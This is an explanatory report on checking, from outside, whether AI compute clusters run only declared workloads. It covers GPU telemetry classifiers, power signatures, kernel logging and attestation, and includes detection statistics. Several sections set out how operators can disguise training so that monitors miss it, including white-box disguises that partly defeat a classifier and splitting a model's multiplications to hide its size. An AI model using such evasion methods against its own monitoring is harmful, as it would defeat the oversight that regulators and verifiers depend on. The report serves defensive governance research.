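# Verifying That a Compute Cluster Runs Only Approved Workloads

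## What a verifier needs to know about a cluster

Workload verification is the practice of checking, from outside an organisation, which jobs its computers run. In AI governance, these computers are clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. A workload is any job a cluster runs, such as training a model, serving it to users or simulating the weather. The operator, the party that runs the cluster, declares what work its hardware does. A verifier tries to find out whether this declaration is true. The verifier might be a regulator, a treaty inspector or a cloud company with doubts about a customer.

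Verification is hard because the verifier is usually not allowed to look inside the cluster. Model weights, training data and code are highly sensitive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that avoiding leaks of secrets has been politically crucial to international verification in the past. So most proposals rely on indirect evidence. A verifier could read the counters that chips already report, record which programs the chips execute, measure their power draw from outside, compare these signals with recordings of declared work, or rerun small samples of the work.

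### Where the demand comes from

Training compute is one of the few properties of an advanced AI model that a law can regulate with a numerical threshold. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government any training run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, typically multiplications or additions). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations.

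Thresholds like these depend on figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that in April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The UK relied on voluntary testing agreements. On that evidence, the rules in force in spring 2026 did not require workload verification, although the thresholds make little sense without something like it. The idea of monitoring the hardware goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs.

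Treaty proposals require a verifier to know much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would rule out training new models on a scale already reached. Under such a treaty, whether a cluster is legal depends on whether it is training a model or running one, so Scher and colleagues make that distinction the starting point of chip monitoring. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. Ansari's survey also covers broader proposals for slowing or stopping development, including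 a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on operations with chip licences and registries. The survey notes that such schemes depend on hardware that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.

Verification also interests people who don't want a halt. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it can't confirm that its rivals are restraining theirs. They also give a commercial reason for verification. If an exporter could verify how buyers use AI chips, the United States might be able to replace some of its country-wide export bans with narrower rules.

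### A cluster that only serves a model

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 GPUs, and its operator declares that they are used only to serve one language model to its users. The verifier worries that some are training another model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies essentially this situation, with training hidden inside a declared inference workload.

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Training adjusts the weights in repeated steps. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, they use the errors in those predictions to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. The optimiser update then changes the weights. When many GPUs share one run, they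 also have to exchange gradients, usually at every step, which synchronises their activity.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the extra operations consume energy whatever software issues them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), however, is a lighter form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a disguise in which the operator scatters small LoRA updates through ordinary inference, which makes training slower.

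Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. It has two phases. In prefill, the GPUs can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so the chips typically spend much of decode fetching numbers from memory. A verifier therefore can't treat inference as one signal. A cluster that receives long documents and returns short summaries will look different from one that writes long answers to short questions, and prefill resembles the forward half of a training step much more closely than decode does.

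Training and inference both run on the chip as GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a program function, such as a matrix multiplication, that the GPU executes in many parallel threads, and a single forward pass launches a long sequence of them. An operating-system kernel, by contrast, is the core of a system such as Linux and controls other programs' access to the hardware. Proposals to record kernels refer to GPU kernels, but the operating-system kernel also matters to a verifier because whoever controls it may be able to falsify the recording.

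### What class of work, how much, and exactly which

Verification can mean checking what kind of work ran, how much of it ran, or whether it was exactly the work the operator declared, and discussions often confuse these questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could check on a regulator's behalf, separates them. Workload classification puts a job into a category such as large-scale training or inference. Compute accounting estimates the number of operations. Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the particular code or data, such as which model a customer deployed. Heim, Fist and colleagues judged classification and accounting feasible, or likely feasible, from data that providers mostly collect already, at least for large-scale work. They judged detailed verification impossible without direct access to the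 customer's code or data, unless secure hardware matured enough to prove such facts without revealing the rest.

For some rules, a verifier only needs to estimate a cluster's total compute, because no single job inside the cluster can use more than that. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 days, at 34% of their peak speed, to perform 10^26 operations. If the 10,000 GPUs in the example were H100s running at the same percentage of peak speed, they would need about 540 days. A verifier enforcing only the old US threshold could therefore establish, without classifying any workloads, that no single run on this cluster had crossed it within the last year.

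By the same arithmetic, the full cluster would reach the treaty's much lower threshold of 10^24 operations in about five and a half days. If the operator served its model on 9,000 GPUs and secretly trained on the other 1,000, the hidden run would cross that threshold in about 54 days but would need nearly fifteen years to reach 10^26. The size of the diversion that the verifier must be able to detect therefore depends almost entirely on which threshold applies.

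A developer can also get around any total that a verifier keeps for one site by splitting a run between several providers, so that each sees only a harmless amount. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the running total, because the rate can show that a customer has access to enough hardware for a reportable run even when the total at that provider stays low.

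None of these answers implies the others. If the operator replaced the declared model with a more dangerous one of similar size, a classifier would correctly label the workload as inference and the number of operations could match the declaration, but the declaration would be false. A verifier might also re-run a sample of the declared responses, find them all genuine, and still not know what another 1,000 GPUs in the cluster were running. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to bound the amount of hidden computation, but assumes that the declared work really ran because a power meter can't confirm it.

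Baker and colleagues organise the problem around the declaration instead. For the example, the verifier would have to establish:

- that the serving work happened as the operator described it;
- that this work, accurately described, complies with the rules (the served model may, say, need a safety evaluation);
- that the 10,000 GPUs did nothing else on a large scale;
- that the operator has no other large cluster which it failed to declare.

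An operator who wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so excellent evidence on one adds little if the evidence on another is weak. Measurements of a known cluster can't help with hidden clusters or settle which workloads a rule should allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all network traffic in and out of a data centre, addresses only whether the declared work is what ran and whether anything undeclared ran beside it.

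### "Nothing prohibited" is not "only what is approved"

If the operator in the example used idle GPUs at night for an undeclared physics simulation, this would comply with a rule that the cluster must not train models. But it would violate a rule that the cluster may run only what its operator declared, however harmless the simulation was.

The two rules call for different tests. To check that nothing prohibited ran, a verifier can collect labelled examples of training and of permitted work, fit a classifier to them, and apply it to the operator's chips. The examples have to include disguised training, so the verifier has to anticipate the disguises. To check that only approved work ran, the verifier can record the signals of the declared work on the operator's own hardware and later flag any departure from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher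 and Thiergart, 2024) sketches a version in which an inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are running inference on a specific model, measures their power draw meanwhile, and afterwards monitors only the power draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this method the signature check.

Kimpson argues that a signature check is harder to evade than a classifier. Hidden training can evade a classifier by looking unlike training, but to pass a signature check it has to look like this operator's declared serving, which is a much narrower target. An honest operator's signal could also stop matching the recordings after a new version of the serving software or a change in what users ask for, and somebody would then have to decide whether to investigate or record again. Scher and Thiergart leave open how stable such signatures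 remain over time and how finely a verifier should define a workload.

### Who controls the machine

Any claim that a method resists cheating depends on what the cheater controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader.

A cloud tenant, which rents GPUs on somebody else's cluster, chooses its own programs but does not control the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides a machine between customers) or the hardware. The verifier in this case is the cloud provider, which can read the chips' counters through software the tenant cannot modify. The tenant can change the readings by changing its workload, but it cannot replace them with false ones.

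The operator of a dedicated cluster, as in the running example, controls the whole software stack and schedules every job. This operator could also switch off the reporting or send the verifier invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to such an operator only if a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to the chip, prevents both. Kimpson instead assumes that the verifier owns a current probe on the GPU's power supply, and that the operator can run any software but cannot reach the probe. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a harsher setting, in which the verifier may be unable to trust either the host computer or the GPU.

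An adversary's resources matter as well as its access. Scher and Thiergart, who consider governments as adversaries, note that a state could accept 20% slower training if that made the training look like inference. A start-up renting compute by the hour might not accept that slowdown.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

Detectors of this kind classify short stretches of signal, called observation windows, which last about 5 to 60 seconds in the recent experiments. A window can contain more than one kind of work, so experimenters need a rule for labelling it. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a window as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rates.

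Suppose that a verifier tests a detector on 10,000 windows whose true content is known. The counts below are invented.

| True content of the window | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Inference | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |

Accuracy is the share of windows that the detector gets right, (950 + 8,730) / 10,000, or 96.8%. Recall is the share of training windows that it flags, 950 / 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent windows that it flags, 270 / 9,000, or 3%. Accuracy is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of windows in the test. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate here.

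These rates are close to real ones. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate on ordinary and disguised workloads together, and accuracy hardly changed between 5-second and 30-second windows. A verifier can trade missed detections against false positives by changing the score at which the detector raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives than a cloud provider that doesn't want to wrongly accuse its customers.

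With 30-second windows, 10,000 GPUs produce 28.8 million windows a day. At a 3% false-positive rate, an honest operator would trigger about 864,000 flags daily. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags before raising an alarm. Kimpson's monitor requires flags in three out of five consecutive windows. If false flags were independent of each other, that rule would cut a 3% false-flag rate to about 0.026%, but more than 7,000 sets of five windows a day across the cluster would still meet the condition. The real number is probably higher, because an honest job that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next.

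## Classifying workloads from the telemetry that GPUs already report

The easiest way to check a cluster is to read the telemetry that its GPUs already report. Telemetry means measurements of a machine's state while it runs, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 reports these measurements through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a standard software interface. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the workload, and they contain no model weights, code or training data.

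A verifier could therefore start with chips that data centres already own. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Rahman and Tajdari, who have tested the telemetry approach most thoroughly, also argue that their results are a lower bound, because a verifier who could also read finer counters or measure power at the wall would have more evidence. The approach works only if a few coarse physical readings are enough to distinguish training from other workloads, and if those readings are genuine.

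### What cloud providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers often already collected the relevant measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. These measurements differ in how much they reveal about the customer's work and how easily the customer could distort them.

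| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
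| The workload itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Depends on the method of checking |

Billing records alone greatly narrow the search. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was far more likely than others to be planning a large training run, and a provider could ignore the vast majority of its other jobs. For the jobs that remained, Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic between them, and exchange little data with the internet. They expected the load from inference to vary more.

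They proposed that providers ask customers what the hardware is for, run a classifier on the measurements, and investigate when its result conflicts with the customer's answer or its confidence is low. This seems a sensible use of an imperfect classifier, since a flag would lead to an inquiry before anybody reported the customer.

This arrangement works poorly for some customers. On "bare-metal" machines the customer runs all the software, so the provider has difficulty reading the chips' counters. Several leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does, so the provider may have a reason to collude with them. The signals also depend on current architectures and training algorithms, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

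### Earlier classifiers for mining and cluster jobs

Security researchers worked on a similar problem before it came up in AI governance: detecting covert cryptomining, the secret use of somebody else's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Like hidden training, cryptomining repeats a heavy computation. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) looked for it with hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), the registers in which a processor counts events such as instructions executed.

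One study recorded 28 kinds of CPU event, ten times a second, on each of two laptops while they either mined one of eleven cryptocurrencies or did one of eleven other demanding jobs, such as encoding video or running a game. The study used these recordings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. The classifier separated mining from the other jobs with at least 99.9% accuracy, and five-second recordings were enough for near-perfect results.

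Accuracy also stayed above 99% when the test used a Bitcoin-mining program that was missing from the training data. Gangwal and colleagues say this is because every program for mining a given currency has to run the same core algorithm. But a profile from one processor model did not work on another. They also did not test miners who tried to hide, because they assumed that a miner wouldn't accept the loss of speed and profit from disguising the program. A developer with a strategic reason to train in secret may well accept the slower speed.

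*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a working GPU cluster. Its classifiers used about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors, covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power, to identify which of 26 neural-network architectures a job was training. The highest accuracy was 93.02%, from a random forest that used only how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together in the middle of a job. On the first 60 seconds of each job, the highest accuracy was 83.17%, possibly because all the jobs begin by loading and preparing data in much the same way.

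Every labelled job in this dataset was AI training, so the data can't show whether a classifier would confuse training with inference or scientific computing. Ansari nonetheless cites the 95% accuracy that a later classifier reached on the same data as accuracy at identifying AI training, and Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that machine learning can be distinguished from other computing. High accuracy on this dataset does suggest that ordinary sensors record quite a lot of detail, perhaps more than is needed to tell whether a job is training.

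Nobody, as Ansari noted in April 2026, had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published their attempt two months later.

### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML signals once a second: how busy the GPU is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host computer. Finer measurements can greatly slow the workload being measured. Rahman and Tajdari report that the profiler behind WAVE, a 2026 system for checking inference, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a workload's running time.

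They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation.

| What ran | Runs | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, fine-tuning, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to resemble inference or other work |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, also image and speech models |
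| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptomining, rendering, idle GPUs |

The experiments took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. That is long enough for a training loop to reach a steady pattern, but much shorter than a frontier training run or a daily cycle of peaks and lulls in user traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari had to classify these runs by how the chip's readings change over time, because a single snapshot would not be enough. One common way to characterise a computation is its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They tried 286 non-training configurations on one type of H100, and 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range typical of training. In some cases, prefill matched training almost exactly.

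Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into windows, mostly of 5 to 30 seconds, and reduced each window to 166 features. Of these, 117 are plain statistics, thirteen for each signal, such as its average, spread and extremes. Others measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier, whether the power draw has a rhythm, whether memory use is climbing, and how much of the time the GPU sits idle. Because the signals are read only once a second, the features can't capture a rhythm that repeats faster than every two seconds, and quick training steps blur into an average. Rahman and Tajdari leave faster sampling to future work.

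A random forest of 400 trees gave the best results, with 98.2% accuracy. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 89.8%. The gap suggests that the features matter in combination. For instance, the same amount of power fluctuation may indicate a different workload when memory use is also growing.

For practical use, they split the classification between two forests. The first uses all the features to classify the work as machine learning or something else. If it is machine learning, the second classifies it as training or not, without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Leaving those out makes it harder for an operator to pass training off as inference by copying the levels of a chip built for inference, but it also means the second forest does not directly use total energy use, the basis of their physical argument about training.

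### How much the 98.2% covers

The classifier's headline rates are 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall and 3.06% false positives, measured on 30-second windows. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, then repeatedly trained on four and tested on the fifth. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group, so the classifier could not score well by matching test windows to training windows from the same run.

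The classifier could still benefit from having trained on another run of the same program. The paper gives slightly different totals for distinct workloads in different places, but by any of them the average workload ran about nine times. The 98.2% figure therefore mostly measures accuracy on programs that were also in the training data.

A stricter test removed each ordinary workload from the training data in turn and then tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 97.6%, barely lower than in the less strict test. I think this result is more useful to a regulator, who will keep encountering programs that nobody has recorded.

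Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs for all nine GPU models. Yet the 3.06% false-positive rate also comes entirely from undisguised work, because every disguised run was training. The examples of disguised training probably made the classifier more likely to flag undisguised inference as well. If so, a cloud provider that didn't expect evasion could leave those examples out and have far fewer false alarms.

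Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 97.4%. It depends heavily on how much of the work is training, and the reported rates imply that a little over half of the test windows contained training. In a cluster where only one window in a hundred did, about three in four flags would be false at the same error rates.

Rahman and Tajdari also checked the GPU's power readings from NVML against those from a smart plug powering the whole desktop computer, over 49 runs. During ordinary work, each extra watt in the NVML reading corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguises kept the CPU so busy that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for honest AI and scientific work. The NVML readings didn't include this extra power because they cover only the GPU.

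### GPU models missing from the training data

A regulator can't wait for new recordings every time a chip comes out, and the cryptomining profiles had failed on an unfamiliar processor. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after training it on the other eight. It reached 100% on every model except the B200, for which the result is given as 99.4% in the paper's text and 99.8% in a table.

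The variety of the training data seems to explain the success. A classifier trained on only one data-centre GPU model was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. So a verifier would need recordings from several kinds of chip, though not necessarily from the kind under inspection.

These near-perfect scores appear to cover only undisguised work. The ninth GPU model ran many of the same programs as the other eight, and some of the models are very similar, such as two versions of the A100 with different amounts of memory. A new generation of chips running new software would be a harder test. The experiments did not include AMD or Huawei GPUs, or Google's and Amazon's own chips.

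### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against an adversary by acting as both attacker and defender. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, measured how well these worked, and retrained the classifier on them, sometimes adding new features. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

The classifier detected a disguise 100% of the time after training on examples of it. An evader would try something new, so the more useful test is to train the classifier on ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then measure how often it detects the family left out.

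| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection after training on ordinary work only | Detection after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Altering how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
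| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

The middle column shows that a classifier trained without examples of evasion is easy to fool. Simple changes in round 1 could hide most of the training workloads from it. Adding examples of some disguises to its training data greatly improved its detection of others. Average detection of an unseen family was 95.2% across the first 18 families, and 92.2% when including the two white-box families of round 5, in which the evader knew how the classifier worked.

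Both averages weight every family equally, but an evader wouldn't choose a family at random. Five of the 20 families stayed below 90%, and the weakest result outside round 5 was 59%. Some "unseen" families were also only partly new, because they adapt ideas from others that remained in the training data.

In round 5, the evader had access to the internals of the round 4 classifier, and the new disguises escaped it up to 94% of the time. Retraining raised detection to 87% for one family of white-box disguises and 43% for the other. The evader could not study the retrained version. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an evader with such access could always defeat the classifier.

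A verifier can miss many individual windows and still detect a training run. Each GPU produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds in a day. If a 43% detection rate held for each window, a GPU running disguised training all day would trigger more than 1,200 flags, compared with about 90 for an average GPU doing legitimate work. A verifier could easily tell the two apart by counting flags over a day. But false flags may cluster in a few legitimate jobs, and counting for longer would not clear those jobs.

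All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework. Rahman and Tajdari did not test disguises written in custom GPU code, which can control the chip's activity more finely. Leading developers employ people who can write such code, so this omission is significant if the operator under suspicion is one of them.

### Training spread over several GPUs

Any training run large enough to concern a regulator needs many GPUs, so the multi-GPU results are the most relevant. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of multi-GPU disguise on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs. The detection rate was at least 99.6% for each family, even when the classifier had not trained on that family. They argue that GPUs sharing a training run have to communicate in characteristic ways, which an evader must hide in addition to the other signs of training.

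Their explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same machine, but none of the nine signals measures that traffic. The two traffic signals cover only PCIe, so the classifier must have relied on some indirect effect, perhaps changes in power or utilisation while the GPUs exchanged data.

The multi-GPU disguises were also fairly weak. A classifier trained only on ordinary work already detected at least 72% of each type, and the disguises were adapted from single-GPU ones that the later classifier had been retrained on. The results are good evidence that training across eight GPUs is hard to hide with these methods, but weaker evidence that nobody could devise a better one.

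### What a label of "training" or "not training" leaves open

For the cluster of 10,000 GPUs that serves a language model, the evidence is weakest on innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their experiments did not include inference servers with many simultaneous users, which this operator claims to run. The false-positive rate on such a cluster could be lower than 3% or much higher. Their list of training runs also doesn't mention reinforcement learning, in which a language model typically generates many answers and then learns from their scores. Much of that process is inference, so it may be hard to classify even when nobody has disguised it.

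A correct label would not identify the model either. Work by Tang and colleagues suggests that similar readings can sometimes distinguish architectures. But two models with the same architecture and different weights perform the same operations on different numbers, so readings taken once a second would probably look almost identical.

The classifier is most useful where the rules forbid all training, because any confirmed detection is then a violation. It is much less useful where some training is allowed. Suppose the operator may fine-tune its model on 200 of the GPUs but uses them to train a different model. The classifier would correctly label the work as training, and the verifier would not detect the substitution. The verifier would need evidence about the programs that the GPUs executed to distinguish the two runs.

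## Recording which GPU kernels run

Kernel metadata lists which kernels (functions) the GPUs ran, in what order and on how much data. This could help a verifier tell the permitted fine-tuning from the training of a different model. The metadata leaves out the numbers the kernels process, so it contains no weights, prompts or training data.

### What a monitor can log when a kernel launches

A program on the host computer's CPU controls the GPU. It copies data into the GPU's memory, launches one kernel after another and reads back the results. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA chips. A compiler turns the kernel's source code into an intermediate language, PTX, and then into SASS, the machine code of a particular GPU architecture. The second step happens either in advance or at launch. The CUDA runtime, NVIDIA's software layer for running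 such programs, picks the machine code that suits the chip, copies it to the GPU and passes a launch command to the driver.

The launch command includes the launch dimensions, which are the number of thread blocks and the number of threads in each block. The GPU distributes the blocks across its processor cores, which execute the threads in groups of 32 called warps. A monitor can record data at each of these stages.

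| Where the monitor sits | What it can log |
|---|---|
| At the launch call on the CPU | Kernel name, launch dimensions, order and time of the requests |
| Where the runtime loads the machine code | A hash of the code (a short number that changes if any byte of the code changes) |
| At the GPU's performance counters | Instructions executed, bytes read and written, duration |
| Inside the kernel | The path taken through the code, timing of its parts |

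Developers already use most of these records to find out why their programs are slow. *EROICA* (2025), which describes a system for troubleshooting large training runs, lists the usual tools, including NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, which records a timeline of CPU activity, GPU work and memory transfers, and Nsight Compute, which measures individual kernels. NVML, the source of the coarse telemetry, reports only the state of the whole device.

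### A training step beside a decode step

Take a simplified language model with 32 layers, each of which multiplies its input by four weight matrices. A final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token. The server is answering 64 users at once, so each decode step processes 64 tokens. A training step on the same model processes eight texts of 4,096 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. The logs would look roughly like this:

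| Stage | Decode step | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Forward through the layers | 128 weight multiplications on 64 tokens each; attention kernels that read a cache of earlier tokens | 128 weight multiplications on 32,768 tokens each; attention kernels that process whole texts |
| End of the forward pass | 1 multiplication, then kernels that choose the next token | 1 multiplication, then kernels that compute the error |
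| Backward through the layers, last layer first | Nothing | 258 multiplications, plus backward versions of the attention and other kernels |
| Update | Nothing | Optimiser kernels that rewrite the weights |

The backward pass has 258 multiplications, two for each of the 129 in the forward pass. One computes how the error depends on the layer's input, and the other how it depends on the weights.

Launch dimensions also differ greatly between decode and training. If a thread block computes a square of 128 by 128 output values and the matrix has 4,096 columns, one multiplication needs 32 blocks in the decode step and 8,192 in the training step. But prefill, which processes whole prompts, can produce launches as large as those in training. Backward kernels, and especially optimiser kernels, are therefore more reliable evidence of training, since serving a model does not require updating its weights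 between answers.

These entries can also distinguish one kind of training from another. LoRA fine-tuning can skip the multiplications that compute gradients for the original weights, and its optimiser updates only the small added matrices. If the operator had permission to run LoRA on the 200 GPUs but ran full training instead, the log would contain many kernels that LoRA doesn't need.

The best argument for recording kernels is that a verifier could use the records to check whether the approved program ran. The verifier could compare the operator's logs with the hashes, launch dimensions and usual order of the declared software's kernels, and flag anything that didn't match. The undeclared physics simulation would show up as unfamiliar code even if it drew as much power as serving. A launch log would also record brief events, such as an optimiser update that takes a tenth of a second and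 may not be visible in telemetry read once a second.

However, a matching log would not prove that the approved model ran. Like coarse telemetry, a kernel log may not distinguish two models that differ only in their weights. It may also not show that the operator fine-tuned its model on forbidden material.

### WAVE and the size of a model

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses per-kernel readings taken during inference to test claims about an AI model's size. The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, shows that the system, WAVE, reads performance counters through Nsight Compute and has run on NVIDIA's H100 and two of its consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and 5080.

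The method works because a matrix multiplication has to load its matrix. In a standard transformer layer, the model multiplies each token's representation by three matrices to get the queries, keys and values that attention needs. If the representation has d numbers and each matrix is d by d, the three matrices contain 3d² weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with d = 4,096 has to load about 101 megabytes for this operation, and one with d = 3,072 about 57 megabytes. So a counter of bytes loaded gives an estimate of d, and the number of times the operation repeats gives the number of layers. Real kernels may load some data twice or find it in a cache, so the observed values can differ from the theoretical ones. The repository includes a comparison of the two for this operation.

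WAVE checks claims about a model's minimum or maximum size. A minimum matters to a cloud customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the provider is running a smaller one. A maximum would matter under a rule that capped the size of the models a cluster may run. The tests for the minimum use several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. In each, the claimed minimum is either 25% below the true size, in which case WAVE should not flag the claim, or 25% above it, in which case it should. The scripts look for a "solution", apparently a set of model dimensions that fits the readings and violates the claim.

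The maximum-size test includes an adversarial operator who splits a large model's matrix multiplications into smaller ones to make the model look small. The sept-usc repository contains data for one case with no splits, three in which every linear layer is split, and ten with one to five randomly chosen splits. All of them use the same small configuration, with d = 1,024. The test covers only one way to evade checks based on kernel metadata, and doesn't include forged readings or training hidden inside inference.

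Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel, with a profiling overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%. Both figures deserve some caution because WAVE's repository has scripts that measure the overhead, but its documentation gives neither an overhead nor an accuracy. The accuracy deserves especial caution because it is unclear what it refers to. Rahman and Tajdari describe the task as telling families of inference workload apart, whereas the repository describes checks on model size.

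### Checking that the code behaved as expected

A hash identifies the code a program loaded, but the code may behave differently when it runs. Security researchers study this problem because a hacker can sometimes take over a GPU program by feeding it malicious input. Their solutions resemble what a verifier would need, but they assume the owner is honest and protect against an intruder.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares the counters of a running kernel with recordings from a trusted run. Comparing one long recording with another works poorly on a GPU, because scheduling and other programs shift the timing. *ShadowScope* therefore divides the recording into kernels and checks each separately. It inserts a tiny marker function before and after each kernel to find the boundaries. The marker performs an operation that most GPU programs rarely use, so the counter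 for that operation jumps at every boundary. The marker can also encode the input size, which helps the checker select the right recording.

The checker accepts a segment if its correlation with the recording exceeds 0.8, and it raises an alarm only after four rejections in a row. Almusaddar and colleagues tested the checker against four attacks on a V100 data-centre GPU and an RTX 4060 consumer card, with 100 recordings each of normal and attacked runs for every program.

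| Attack | Average detection | Average false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping or blanking layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory by rapid repeated access (Rowhammer) | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

The second row bears most directly on workload verification. When the attack removed one of the eight kernels in a small image classifier, the recording showed the gap. A verifier could similarly check declared work for missing or additional steps. False alarms were most common for very short kernels, reaching 25% for a sorting program, because the counters sometimes supplied fewer than 20 readings before a kernel finished. Many kernels in a decode step are also short. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would be high for a server that runs its model dozens of times a second.

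Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the counters. They also note that NVIDIA's profiling interface, CUPTI, covers only kernels in the same context as the profiler, which roughly means the same program's session on the GPU. A profiler attached to the declared serving program would therefore miss a training program running beside it. This hardly matters if the attacker is an intruder inside a known program, but a separate program would be the obvious place for a dishonest operator to hide work.

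WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues published in July 2026, uses control-flow attestation to check both the path a kernel takes through its code and the launch that started it. The verifier computes every legitimate path through a program in advance, and the device then sends the verifier a record of the path the program took. Tracing a GPU's thousands of threads separately would produce far too much data. WarpGuard usually needs only one entry per warp, because the 32 threads in a warp execute the same instruction unless a branch in the code divides them.

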